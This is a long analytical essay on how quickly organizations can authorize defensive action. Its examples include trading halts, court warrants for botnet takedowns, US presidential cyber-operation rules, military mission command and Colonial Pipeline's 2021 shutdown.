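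Two monitoring teams should have caught the mistake earlier. The system sent 284 alerts within six seconds to a desk that was covering for colleagues on leave. That desk called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall with the alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks in Britain, adds that the second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the first desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

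EU rules for algorithmic trading, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, require firms' monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's alerts arrived about that fast, but the speed did not help because the people who received the alerts did not act on them.

The bank could have stopped the whole order automatically. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a group of orders since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The intended sale was about a seventieth of the limit and the mistaken one was 111 times the limit, so a program could have told them apart without any judgement. There is no such clear boundary with the accounts clerk's stolen password, because an attacker's login can look just like the clerk's.

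Automatic limits also need people to maintain them. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. At 5 per cent, the system would have suspended more of the orders.

### Evidence on trading halts

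After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges tested a rule that paused trading in a large company's share for five minutes on all US exchanges if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Berman called the trial successful after it had paused about a dozen shares, but saw room for improvement. US exchanges later moved to price bands, which let trading continue within set limits and pause it only if the price stays at a limit.

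A trading halt may encourage the selling it is meant to prevent. If traders expect trading to stop, they may rush to sell while they still can, which pushes the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits that description. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January prices fell 5 per cent within about 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so the circuit breaker was probably not the only reason for the rush to sell. But the small gap between the two thresholds gave sellers little time to wait before the market closed.

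American circuit breakers did better in March 2020, when falls of 7 per cent halted the whole market on four days. Prices did not fall as far as the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that operate the system, and again nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

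Research on individual shares is more mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared paused shares on the Nasdaq exchange with similar ones that kept trading. They found that pauses helped traders settle on a new price, but prices then became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. A pause can therefore give people time to think, but they may still face a difficult market when trading resumes.

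Some automatic protections make a price fall worse. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices dropped after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Exchanges' software closed the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade and no longer had enough collateral. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of such closures within a day. Each closure protected a lender, but the forced sales also pushed prices down and could trigger more closures.

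### Machines stop, people restart

Citigroup's software could suspend orders automatically, but a member of staff had to release them. Many firms in the Flash Crash had the same arrangement. Stopping requires only a measurable threshold agreed in advance, but restarting safely often requires finding out what went wrong. CME's five-second pause ended automatically, but it was meant to let buyers return, not to repair a fault.

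A security team could divide the work in the same way. In the example of the clerk's laptop, the company could isolate the machine after 26 minutes and then ask the duty manager for permission to reconnect it. The attacker, who needs 29 minutes to reach a second machine, would be cut off before the five-minute call began. If the manager took eight hours to answer, the clerk would have no laptop overnight, but the attacker would gain nothing from the wait.

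The arrangement works less well when the stop itself causes harm, as it did for shares that lost their buyers. It also depends on people being careful about when they restart. OpenAI, for example, resumed its cybersecurity tests too soon.

A defender could instead copy the circuit breaker and slow everyone down for a few minutes. For instance, a company could delay all large outbound data transfers when its software detects a suspicious one. A five-minute delay would cover the duty manager's entire call, provided the analyst had already worked out what to propose.

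### What markets can undo

Exchanges can reverse some of the damage. After the Flash Crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. A company can similarly restore deleted files from a backup after an attack, but it can't undo the theft of secrets. Even in markets, many losses stand. An investor who sold at 50 per cent below the 2:40 price on 6 May got nothing back, and after Knight's failure the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved. Firms also told regulators that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to buy during a crash.

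An exchange controls the system where the harm happens. Every E-mini trade passed through CME's computers, so one program could pause them all. A company has similar control over its own servers, but not over a supplier's network or the attacker's machines. GitHub's control over its package registry during the worm outbreaks was closer to CME's.

Most of these failures also had no adversary. Knight's old code was not written to stay below a limit, and Citigroup's trader was not hiding the size of the order. An attacker who learns that a company isolates any machine that copies more than a gigabyte an hour can copy slightly less. An attacker can also trigger a safeguard on purpose, for example by making a hospital's server look infected so that the hospital's software disconnects it.

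## How long do courts and governments take to authorize action?

An exchange can halt trading on its own computers, but a defender who traces an attack to someone else's machine usually needs permission from the owner, a court or a government to access it, even to delete the attacker's software.

### Machines that belong to someone else

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to damage one deliberately by sending it code. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, call it the principal legal obstacle to companies that want to hack their attackers. A defender can avoid the problem by getting the owner's permission, but a botnet's computers may have hundreds of thousands of owners who don't know their machines are infected.

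The Act exempts "lawfully authorized" work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, American police have still usually got court authorization for botnet takedowns or worked with foreign partners, so no court has had to decide how far the exemption reaches.

| Route | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order | Federal judge, in a civil lawsuit | Cutting off web addresses or servers that the attackers use |
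| Search warrant under Rule 41 | Usually a magistrate judge | Entering infected machines remotely to copy or delete malware |
| Seizure warrant | Usually a magistrate judge | Taking over web addresses and servers used in a crime |
| Executive approval | The President or a delegate | Disrupting computers outside the government's own networks, often abroad |

A company can apply for a restraining order itself, but only the government can get a warrant. A judge may grant the order ex parte (without hearing the other side) if a warning would let the attackers move their servers. An ex parte order normally lasts two weeks, after which the other side can contest it.

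Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants, which require the government to show probable cause and describe exactly what it will search and seize. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that the rule lets a magistrate judge issue warrants for property in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, so cleaning up one botnet could have taken dozens of applications. The Justice Department asked for a change in 2013. The change took effect on 1 December 2016, and a single judge can now authorize remote searches nationwide if criminals have damaged computers in five or more districts.

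An agent can get a warrant without meeting the judge. A California court used a *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* to authorize a search of computers infected with Qakbot, a program that criminals used to install ransomware. The application is dated 21 August 2023 (Justice Department, 2023), and the FBI began removing Qakbot four days later.

### Eight takedowns

The dates below come mostly from court papers and Justice Department announcements. "By" marks the latest possible date for a step.

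| Operation | Threat active or known | Application filed | Permission granted | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | By 3 Dec 2009 | 22 Feb 2010 | 22 Feb | By 24 Feb |
| Coreflood | About 2002 | 11 Apr 2011 | 11–12 Apr | By 13 Apr |
| GameOver Zeus | Sept 2011 | By 28 May 2014 | 28 May | From 30 May |
| Exchange web shells | 2 Mar 2021 | By 9 Apr 2021 | 9 Apr | By 13 Apr |
| Cyclops Blink | 23 Feb 2022 | By 18 Mar 2022 | 18 Mar | By 6 Apr |
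| Volt Typhoon routers | 24 May 2023 | By 6 Dec 2023 | 6 Dec | Probably by 8 Dec |
| PlugX | By Sept 2023 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2024, then eight more warrants | Aug 2024–Jan 2025 |
| Lumma | 2022 | By 19 May 2025 | By 19 May | 19–21 May |

The clearest record comes from the case against Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. Microsoft sued to cut off the 277 web addresses the botnet's controllers used. ABA Journal reports that the judge held a private hearing and signed the order on the day Microsoft filed the lawsuit. Two days later, Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010) announced that the order had disconnected most of the infected machines from their controllers.

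A court authorized action against Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords, about a day after the government filed its complaint. *FBI Busts Coreflood Botnet* (Schwartz, 2011) dates the complaint to a Monday, two days before the Justice Department announced the operation. Krebs on Security (2011) says the court gave permission the same day, while the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction* dates the restraining order to Tuesday. The order let the FBI replace the controllers' servers with its own and tell the malware on infected PCs to stop running.

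The time a judge takes is harder to measure for search warrants. An agent normally swears to a statement of the evidence before the judge who decides, so the application and approval tend to fall on the same day. The public dates for the Exchange, Cyclops Blink and Volt Typhoon warrants fit that pattern but don't prove it.

The harm from these waits depends on how much damage a botnet does each day. Microsoft counted about 651 million attempts by Waledac to send spam to Hotmail accounts between 3 and 21 December 2009, or roughly 34 million a day. If that rate held, Waledac made about 2.8 billion attempts in the 81 days between the start of the count and the court order. If the judge had taken a full day to decide, that total would have risen by about 1 per cent.

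### The months before the application

Most of the time went into work done before anyone asked a judge. *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010) describes months of investigation into Waledac with the security company Symantec, the University of Washington and others. American authorities had investigated Snake, a Russian espionage program, for nearly 20 years before they disabled it in May 2023. *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Forry) sets out the FBI's evidence for the warrant.

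The Volt Typhoon case shows why preparation can take so long. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that hid its attacks by sending them through the routers of American homes and small businesses. Five countries warned about this publicly on 24 May 2023, according to the FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department. The first warrant came 196 days later. In that time, the FBI had to find infected routers and work out how to remove the KV Botnet malware without breaking them. It tested its commands on the relevant router models because a mistake could have disconnected hundreds of households and businesses.

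In 2021, some of the delay before the FBI acted gave server owners time to act first. Hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small programs that let them back in. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their servers over the following weeks. The FBI then obtained a warrant to delete hundreds of the web shells that remained. With a warrant in the first week, agents would have accessed far more private servers, including many that the owners were about to clean.

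Operations across borders take longer still, because seizing servers in one country warns the controllers in the others. For GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole from bank accounts, Ukrainian police had copied two of the main servers three weeks before the American court order. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes action against Aisuru and three other botnets at the same time as police operations in Canada and Germany. Krebs on Security (2026) dates that operation to 19 March 2026. Ten months earlier, in May 2025, Aisuru had hit the Krebs on Security website with one of the largest floods of traffic recorded up to that time. For another 2026 operation, the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists actions in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United States.

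Approval latency includes more than the day a judge takes to rule. Agents and prosecutors must show probable cause and describe their targets exactly, so they spend some of the months beforehand gathering evidence and drafting papers that the defence itself doesn't need. But much of this preparation also prevents mistakes, and a careful defender would do it without a judge. The public timelines don't separate the work done only for the court from the work a careful defender would do anyway. They also cover applications that succeeded, so they're little help in estimating delays for requests that a judge refused or that prosecutors never made.

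### After the first strike

Once an operation begins, the attacker knows about it and can respond. Defense One (2024) reports that the operators of KV Botnet spent about 19 hours in total on 8, 9 and 11 December trying to retake their routers. They started two days after the first warrant was issued. If the FBI had needed new permission for every countermeasure, even a one-day wait would have been long.

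A court order can authorize countermeasures in advance. In a court-authorized 2024 operation against routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over, agents deleted the malicious files and blocked remote access to them. The Justice Department says the operation also temporarily collected routing information that would expose Russian attempts to thwart it. GameOver Zeus, like Conficker before it, kept generating new web addresses, and the court order against it covered those it would generate in later weeks.

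Repeat applications can also be quick once the groundwork is done. On 19 May 2025 the Justice Department seized two web addresses belonging to Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. The next day Lumma's operators told customers about three replacements, and on 21 May the department seized those too.

The FBI used nine warrants to delete the spying program PlugX from about 4,250 computers between the end of August 2024 and 3 January 2025, when the last warrant expired. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* is the request for the ninth. A search warrant lasts at most 14 days, so nine could cover 126 days, almost exactly the length of the operation. A judge therefore looked at the operation roughly every two weeks, while the clean-up could continue almost without a break.

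None of this would help against attacks that take minutes. A telephone warrant for another company's server would come too late to stop the five-minute theft from Azure, and Slammer had infected most of its victims before a judge could have read an affidavit. In both cases, though, defenders could have acted on their own networks without a court. Legal permission matters more for dismantling the machines attackers use to launch their next attack.

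### Asking the President

Courts authorize action against crime, but their warrants mostly don't apply abroad. The executive branch authorizes military and intelligence operations against foreign computers. In October 2012, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, better known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 or PPD-20, set out the process for approving them. The directive was secret until Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013.

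Under PPD-20, an agency planning an operation first had to "deconflict" it, which meant checking that it wouldn't interfere with another agency's work. If agencies disagreed on policy, the question went to a working group of the National Security Council staff, then to a more senior interagency committee. From there it could go to the Deputies Committee, the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, roughly the cabinet members concerned with security. The government also had to seek consent from countries where it expected effects, with exceptions for self-defence and operations the President had approved.

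The President had to approve any operation reasonably likely to cause "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. The directive set no deadline for any of these decisions.

PPD-20 let the head of a department order an "Emergency Cyber Action" if an attack threatened lives or lasting national damage and there was no time to reach the President. The action had to be limited, nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the department had to report it to the President as soon as feasible. Ghanem's action envelope works in much the same way, but it gives the authority to a machine instead of a senior official.

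### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented case under PPD-20 is Glowing Symphony, in which US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda. In *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, Martelle (2018) reconstructs the planning from declassified documents.

| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 May | An order creates the task force |
| 12 September | Planners produce a concept of operations |
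| 7 October | Progress review |
| 4 November | Plan for notifying others |
| 8 November | Authorization |
| 9 November | Cyber Command issues its order |

Moving from the concept to the authorization took 57 days, or about 30 per cent of the time since the task force began, a much larger share than the judge took in the Waledac case. The planners were still working in October and November, so not all of that time was spent waiting. But the figure may miss delays after 8 November. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command’s growing pains* describes cabinet-level deliberations that held up some of the operation's individual missions.

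At least one agency formally objected to the plan. The Wall Street Journal reports that senior officials eventually settled the dispute, but that the process kept the operation from going ahead as first designed. Cyber Command's review called the approval process "lengthy and difficult", according to SecurityWeek. The agency's name, the length of the dispute and the part of the plan that Cyber Command had to change are blacked out.

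Those who wanted to act also made this complaint. Intelligence agencies were reading some of the Islamic State's communications and stood to lose sources if Cyber Command wrecked the servers. The delay may have weakened the operation, but it didn't ruin it. Cyber Command judged the operation successful overall, and Martelle notes that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly around the time of the authorization.

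### Rules since 2018

In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text remains classified. Drawing on what officials have revealed, Lin (2022) reports in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* that the President can delegate defined powers to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations, and that whoever holds them can settle questions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council.

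CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* quotes a White House official in April 2019 calling the process that replaced PPD-20 much quicker. He was praising his own administration's policy and didn't give a typical wait under either set of rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The Biden administration adjusted the arrangement in 2022. Lin cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon had been able to override the State Department's objections without explaining why or the White House knowing. The revision required the Pentagon to tell both the State Department and the White House why it was going ahead. In December 2025, Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the second Trump administration also planned to re-examine NSPM-13. The administration has not announced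 a replacement.

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that created a separate process for acting against criminal groups abroad. It lets approved American companies hack these groups under government supervision. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must coordinate on each operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They can't approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.

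The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures, but its public text sets no time limit for approving an operation and contains nothing like PPD-20's emergency exception. A company that discovers an imminent attack on a power grid must notify the government at once and may take ordinary lawful defensive steps, but it can't hack the attackers until written approval arrives. A classified annex covers how agencies check for conflicts with one another's operations, and it may also deal with urgent cases.

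Cooper and Chertoff think the return of formal checks may mean the government sees a need to move more slowly when private companies are involved. There may also be few requests to approve. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives of large companies to stay away because the legal and operational risks are unclear.

### Microsoft and No-IP

Microsoft's 2014 lawsuit against No-IP is the standard example of a seizure that harmed bystanders. No-IP, a small Nevada company, gave people fixed web addresses for devices whose numerical addresses kept changing, such as home security cameras. Criminals used the service to control infected machines. On 19 June, without notifying No-IP, Microsoft asked a federal court for control of 23 of the company's domains. The judge agreed on 26 June, and the transfer took effect on 30 June.

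Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious addresses and meant to block only those, but its servers could not handle the rest of the traffic. By No-IP's count, about 4 million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, more than 200 for every malicious one. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem within a day, which No-IP disputed. Microsoft had returned the domains by 3 July. The two companies settled a few days later, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

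The judge took a week, several times as long as the judge in the Waledac case, and still approved the plan. More time would probably not have helped, because the court had heard only from Microsoft. No-IP could have explained how much ordinary traffic its domains carried. The company said it would have shut down the malicious addresses immediately if Microsoft had asked, so a phone call might have been faster and safer than a court order. Microsoft did have some reason for secrecy. It suspected that No-IP was tolerating the abuse, and a warning could have tipped off the criminals.

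The Waledac order handled the same risk by letting the owners contest the shutdown afterwards. They had until 8 March, two weeks after the order. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), the court did not agree to transfer 276 of the addresses permanently until 27 October. The full legal process therefore took eight months, but the botnet was cut off throughout. Allowing objections afterwards works best when the action is reversible. In the Russian router case, for instance, the owners could undo the FBI's changes to the firewall settings.

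### Other people's countries

An operation abroad can harm people whom no American court or agency represents. Servers in Germany may hold a hospital's files alongside the target's, and if an attack passes through a third country's network, that country's government may see it as an ally's attack on its soil. Martelle notes that Glowing Symphony raised political problems because some Islamic State material was stored on infrastructure in allied countries.

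Misidentifying attackers is another danger. *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Nick Carr, a director at Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, as saying that few organizations can repeatedly identify cybercriminals correctly. The August 2026 memorandum adds to this risk by presuming that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If the presumption is wrong, an American company could attack a foreign state's hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations describes similar fears about loosening PPD-20, including that military aims would take priority over intelligence gathering.

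The *Washington Post* reported that in 2008 American military hackers dismantled an online forum that they believed extremists were using to plan attacks in Iraq. The CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up the forum to watch extremists, and the CIA had argued against destroying it. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Officials from several agencies had debated the operation beforehand, so those who approved it had heard the CIA's objection.

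## Does giving authority to people closer to the event shorten the delay?

A request for an American cyber operation could pass through several committees before it reached the President. An organization can shorten such a delay by letting someone closer to the event decide, without handing the decision to a machine. Armies have done this for more than a century. In the practice now called mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it.

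### Mission command

The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea of delegating decisions to Prussia, where defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806 led to decades of reform. The reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, issued only the most essential orders and left tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

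A mission order states the intended result and its purpose but not the method. In April 1864 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant told William Sherman to break up an opposing army and damage the enemy's resources, and left him "free to execute it" in his own way. Sherman's reply included a plan to keep that army too busy to send troops against other Union forces, which showed that he understood the aim.

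The commander sets limits through a short statement of intent, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember. The commander also keeps some decisions. The manual advises tighter control when several units must coordinate closely, the risk is high, or the legal or ethical position is unclear. The arrangement depends on trust, because subordinates have to be competent and believe that the commander will support them after an honest mistake. The commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for how subordinates use it.

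Subordinates must take the initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. If they have time, they contact the commander first. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a brief opportunity, they should act, provided the action serves the commander's intent.

Where possible, they report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander refuses, so silence counts as permission. In the example of the accounts clerk's laptop, the night analyst could message the duty manager, "I'm isolating this laptop in two minutes unless you object." Even if the manager slept through the message, the response would take 28 minutes, one minute less than the attacker needs to reach a second machine.

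The Army's examples are mostly successes. In July 1943 high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, without waiting to regroup, and some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. But the scattered men often had no one to ask for approval, and much of the effect came from the enemy's confusion. Miller writes in *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* that scholars agreed "until recently" that armies using mission command should be more effective. Even if they are, better training could explain part of the difference, and battle results don't measure approval time.

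### Three levels at eight minutes each

Giving authority to someone on site should shorten the delay by removing levels of approval, even if nobody decides any faster. Suppose a request has to pass through three levels, and the person at each one takes eight minutes to hear it, ask questions and decide. Approval takes 24 minutes, but would take eight if one person on site had the authority. A request that needs three people is also more likely to stall because someone can't be reached. If each person is independently reachable 90 per cent of the time, all three are reachable only 73 per cent of the time.

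The clerk's company would need 26 minutes to respond without approval, 34 with one level of approval and 50 with three. Even one level is too slow to stop the attacker who needs 29 minutes. Cutting two levels would change the outcome only for attackers who need between 34 and 50 minutes. The company could stop this attacker by giving the authority to the analyst, who has already examined the alert and doesn't need to explain it to anyone.

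### Air strikes against the Islamic State

The American-led air war against the Islamic State began in August 2014. Over the next two and a half years, the authority to approve strikes moved down several ranks. Most of the dates below come from *Gradualism to a Fault*, a 2021 article by the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Period | Lowest level that could approve |
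|---|---|
| First year | Four-star headquarters in Florida, for strikes that might kill many civilians |
| From September 2015 | A three-star general in Kuwait, then one-star generals overseeing "strike cells" in Baghdad and Erbil |
| About a year later | Colonels in the strike cells |
| From late December 2016 | Some troops on the ground, without going through a strike cell |

The approval level also depended on the target. In April 2016 Colonel Steve Warren, a coalition spokesman, told Military Times that the level rose with the number of civilians at risk (*New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq*, 2016). He said that headquarters delegated approval for a type of target after seeing it repeatedly. Senior officers were therefore learning which requests they could stop reviewing.

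Delegation also added approvers. Lambeth writes that there weren't enough people to approve strikes around the clock until the colonels received authority. At night, the number of approvers may have affected the delay more than the number of approval levels did.

Lambeth gives no approval times from before or after any of these changes. He reports that aircraft dropped fewer than 200 weapons in August 2014 and more than 3,000 a month by July 2016, but they had already dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, before the colonels had any authority. Around that time the government also allowed attacks on more kinds of target, including oil trucks, and sent special forces to help local troops, while planners moved aircraft away from routine patrols. Any of these could have raised the total without making approvals faster.

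Some of the apparent delay also came from refusals. According to Lambeth, the White House always turned down requests to bomb the group's cash stores because civilians might die. Washington later let planners accept a limited number of possible civilian deaths if the target was important enough. A new approver working under looser rules will approve more requests, but not necessarily sooner.

The December 2016 change looks like a more promising test because it removed a specific step. Until then, advisers on the ground had to go through a command centre in Baghdad, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. A coalition spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, said the new arrangement made strikes more responsive, and Iraqi troops in Mosul then advanced faster. But Arab News' *Washington changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight* reports that the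 same directive also sent more coalition troops to the front alongside Iraqi units. An analyst quoted in CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* stresses the need for such close support. The faster advance therefore can't be credited to delegation alone.

### Civilian deaths in Mosul

In March 2017 a 500-pound bomb aimed at two Islamic State snipers killed at least 101 civilians sheltering in the building below them and four more nearby, Time reports. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, said his forces decided on the strike within minutes in a "battlefield emergency". They had no time to check independently for civilians and relied on what commanders in the field could see.

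The Washington Times (2017) reports that commanders denied the relaxed rules had caused the rise in civilian casualties. According to The Cipher Brief, Townsend attributed the rise to the fighting in west Mosul, where buildings stood closer together, many residents could not leave, and the Islamic State had spent two and a half years preparing its defences. His explanation is plausible, though he had a reason to favour it because he had ordered the delegation of authority himself. The two causes are hard to separate because the rules changed only weeks before the fighting moved into the denser half of the city.

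A more senior approver might not have prevented the deaths. The coalition's investigation found that officials had seen no sign of civilians entering the building, and it blamed the blast on the Islamic State. A general looking at the same pictures would probably have approved the strike too, much as headquarters backed the captain of the USS Vincennes. A delay would have helped only if someone had used it to find out who was inside.

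To measure the effect of delegation, researchers would need request and decision times for similar targets before and after each change, along with the number of civilians killed in the resulting strikes. Faster approval would be much less of an improvement if a larger share of strikes killed civilians.

### Slow headquarters

Some of the wait in a chain of approval comes from the staff around the person who decides, so delegation is not the only way to shorten it. Storr (2015), in *Ten Years Observing Command And Control*, describes a corps headquarters in Iraq where someone proposed a community project in Baghdad. Staff needed six days just to arrange the briefings before a brigadier general could approve it. On the fifth day someone noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing, and the headquarters dropped the plan.

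The general's own decision would presumably have taken a small part of those six days. Giving a colonel the authority would have saved little time if the colonel had wanted the same briefings.

Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer, reports that many headquarters more than doubled in size after about 2003. He cites Brooks's law, an observation from software projects that adding people can slow the work because they all have to keep one another informed. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and 20 people form 190. Storr thinks that almost nobody in a headquarters needs to rank above major, and that the layers of more senior staff often slow decisions or make them worse.

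Storr also notes that in Normandy in 1944, without modern computers, up to 12 artillery battalions from three countries could fire on one target within five minutes of a request. He credits voice radio and well-practised drills, so practice may save as much time as changing who decides.

Grounded Curiosity's *Less is More* describes how a handful of people at the commander's forward post kept control of an American brigade in Iraq and its supporting units after an attack on the brigade's main headquarters. Their success in an emergency doesn't show that they could have done this for months. Storr's evidence is also limited, because he reports what he and his colleagues noticed, not the results of controlled experiments, and doesn't count the mistakes that large staffs caught. In *The Changing Character of Command*, he nevertheless recommends detailed orders only at the start of a campaign,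 followed by short orders and delegation.

### Colonial Pipeline

The times are better recorded for Colonial Pipeline, a US company that carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its business computers and told the operations supervisor in the control room, who ordered a halt. According to Colonial Pipeline, employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

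The shutdown itself therefore took about 15 minutes, and about an hour passed between the discovery and the start of the shutdown. The company doesn't say how much of that hour went to triage and how much to approval. It is also unclear whether the supervisor consulted anyone. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a hearing held a month after the attack, chief executive Joseph Blount credits the supervisor with the decision but elsewhere refers to "my decision and the employees' decision". If Blount's approval was needed, he gave it within that hour.

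Colonial gives its staff stop-work authority, a standing permission to halt operations when they see a threat. The supervisor applied this rule to an unfamiliar danger. Blount said the company had trained employees for decades to respond to hazards of every size, down to an extension cord someone might trip over.

The pipeline did not restart until the following Wednesday, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to a senator at the hearing. The supervisor feared that the ransomware would spread to the computers that control the pipeline, but by the time of the hearing investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached them. Blount said that even a 1 per cent chance would have justified the shutdown. Colonial also could not run the pipeline safely without some of its damaged business systems, so at least part of the interruption might have happened anyway.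 The shutdown could not protect the nearly 100 gigabytes of data that the attackers had copied before leaving the note.

Blount kept the ransom decision for himself. He decided that evening to negotiate, after the company had consulted lawyers and security specialists, and Colonial paid the next day. The company had rehearsed the decision it delegated, but it had not rehearsed this one, and its emergency plan did not cover ransom payments.

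### Authority for on-call security staff

A security team can divide authority in the same way, according to the action and the machine or account it affects. The clerk's company might adopt rules like these for the night shift:

| Action | Who decides at night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Analyst | Affects one person and is easy to undo |
| Disable an account used by the payroll program | Analyst, after giving the program's owner two minutes to object | May stop work the analyst can't see |
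| Isolate the payroll server | Duty manager | Could delay everyone's pay |
| Disconnect the company from the internet | Head of technology, or a named deputy after ten minutes without an answer | Interrupts the whole business |

The last rule would prevent an overnight wait for a sleeping executive if the deputy is awake. The rules also have to cover analysts at any outside firm that monitors the network at night.

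Such a table should change with experience, as the approval levels for air strikes did. If the duty manager has approved the last 50 requests to isolate a laptop without changes, asking for approval probably adds little except delay.

Even a large action doesn't always need senior approval. Colonial let a control-room supervisor stop its entire pipeline, probably because stopping is usually the safe choice when something may be wrong with a pipeline, and because staff knew how to do it. A hospital might not let a night analyst shut down its network, since doctors need patient records at night too.

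### When delegates hesitate

The person closest to an event may know too little about what is happening elsewhere. Storr describes regional commands in Afghanistan that each wrote their own campaign plan. When a colleague asked the regional commanders about their headquarters' plan, they called it "useful" and "insightful", as if it were optional advice. In a company, an analyst who quickly isolates one laptop may alert an attacker whom another team is secretly tracking on ten others. The analyst's team needs to know about that investigation before the alarm sounds, because finding out afterwards uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

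Delegates may also doubt that the authority is real. Townsend, who was in charge of the Army's training by 2019, says in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere". The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argues that the Army was controlling its units in increasing detail while its doctrine promised them freedom. An analyst who expects punishment for isolating the wrong machine will phone the manager even though the written rules no longer require it, which brings back the five-minute wait.

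An Army manual from 1941 tried to counter this fear by warning that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgement. Blount did something similar when he told senators, "I stand by our employees' decision" (KVIA, *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*). But he also believed the decision was right, and staff learn more about how they would be treated from what happens to a colleague who shut something down and was clearly wrong.

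Some people given authority to act decide against it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June 2026 when they advised against stopping the test. Moving authority closer to the event cannot correct that kind of misjudgement. The Army's instruction to act when in doubt might correct it, but a security team that followed that instruction would also isolate more harmless machines.

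## Does the side with the faster decision cycle win?

Armies delegate decisions partly because they hope to act before the enemy can respond. The best-known theory of why this should work comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. His OODA loop divides a decision cycle into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Boyd recommended speed mainly as a way to confuse the opponent, but people often shorten his theory to "the faster loop wins". On that reading, any wait for approval would be a serious handicap.

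### What Boyd claimed

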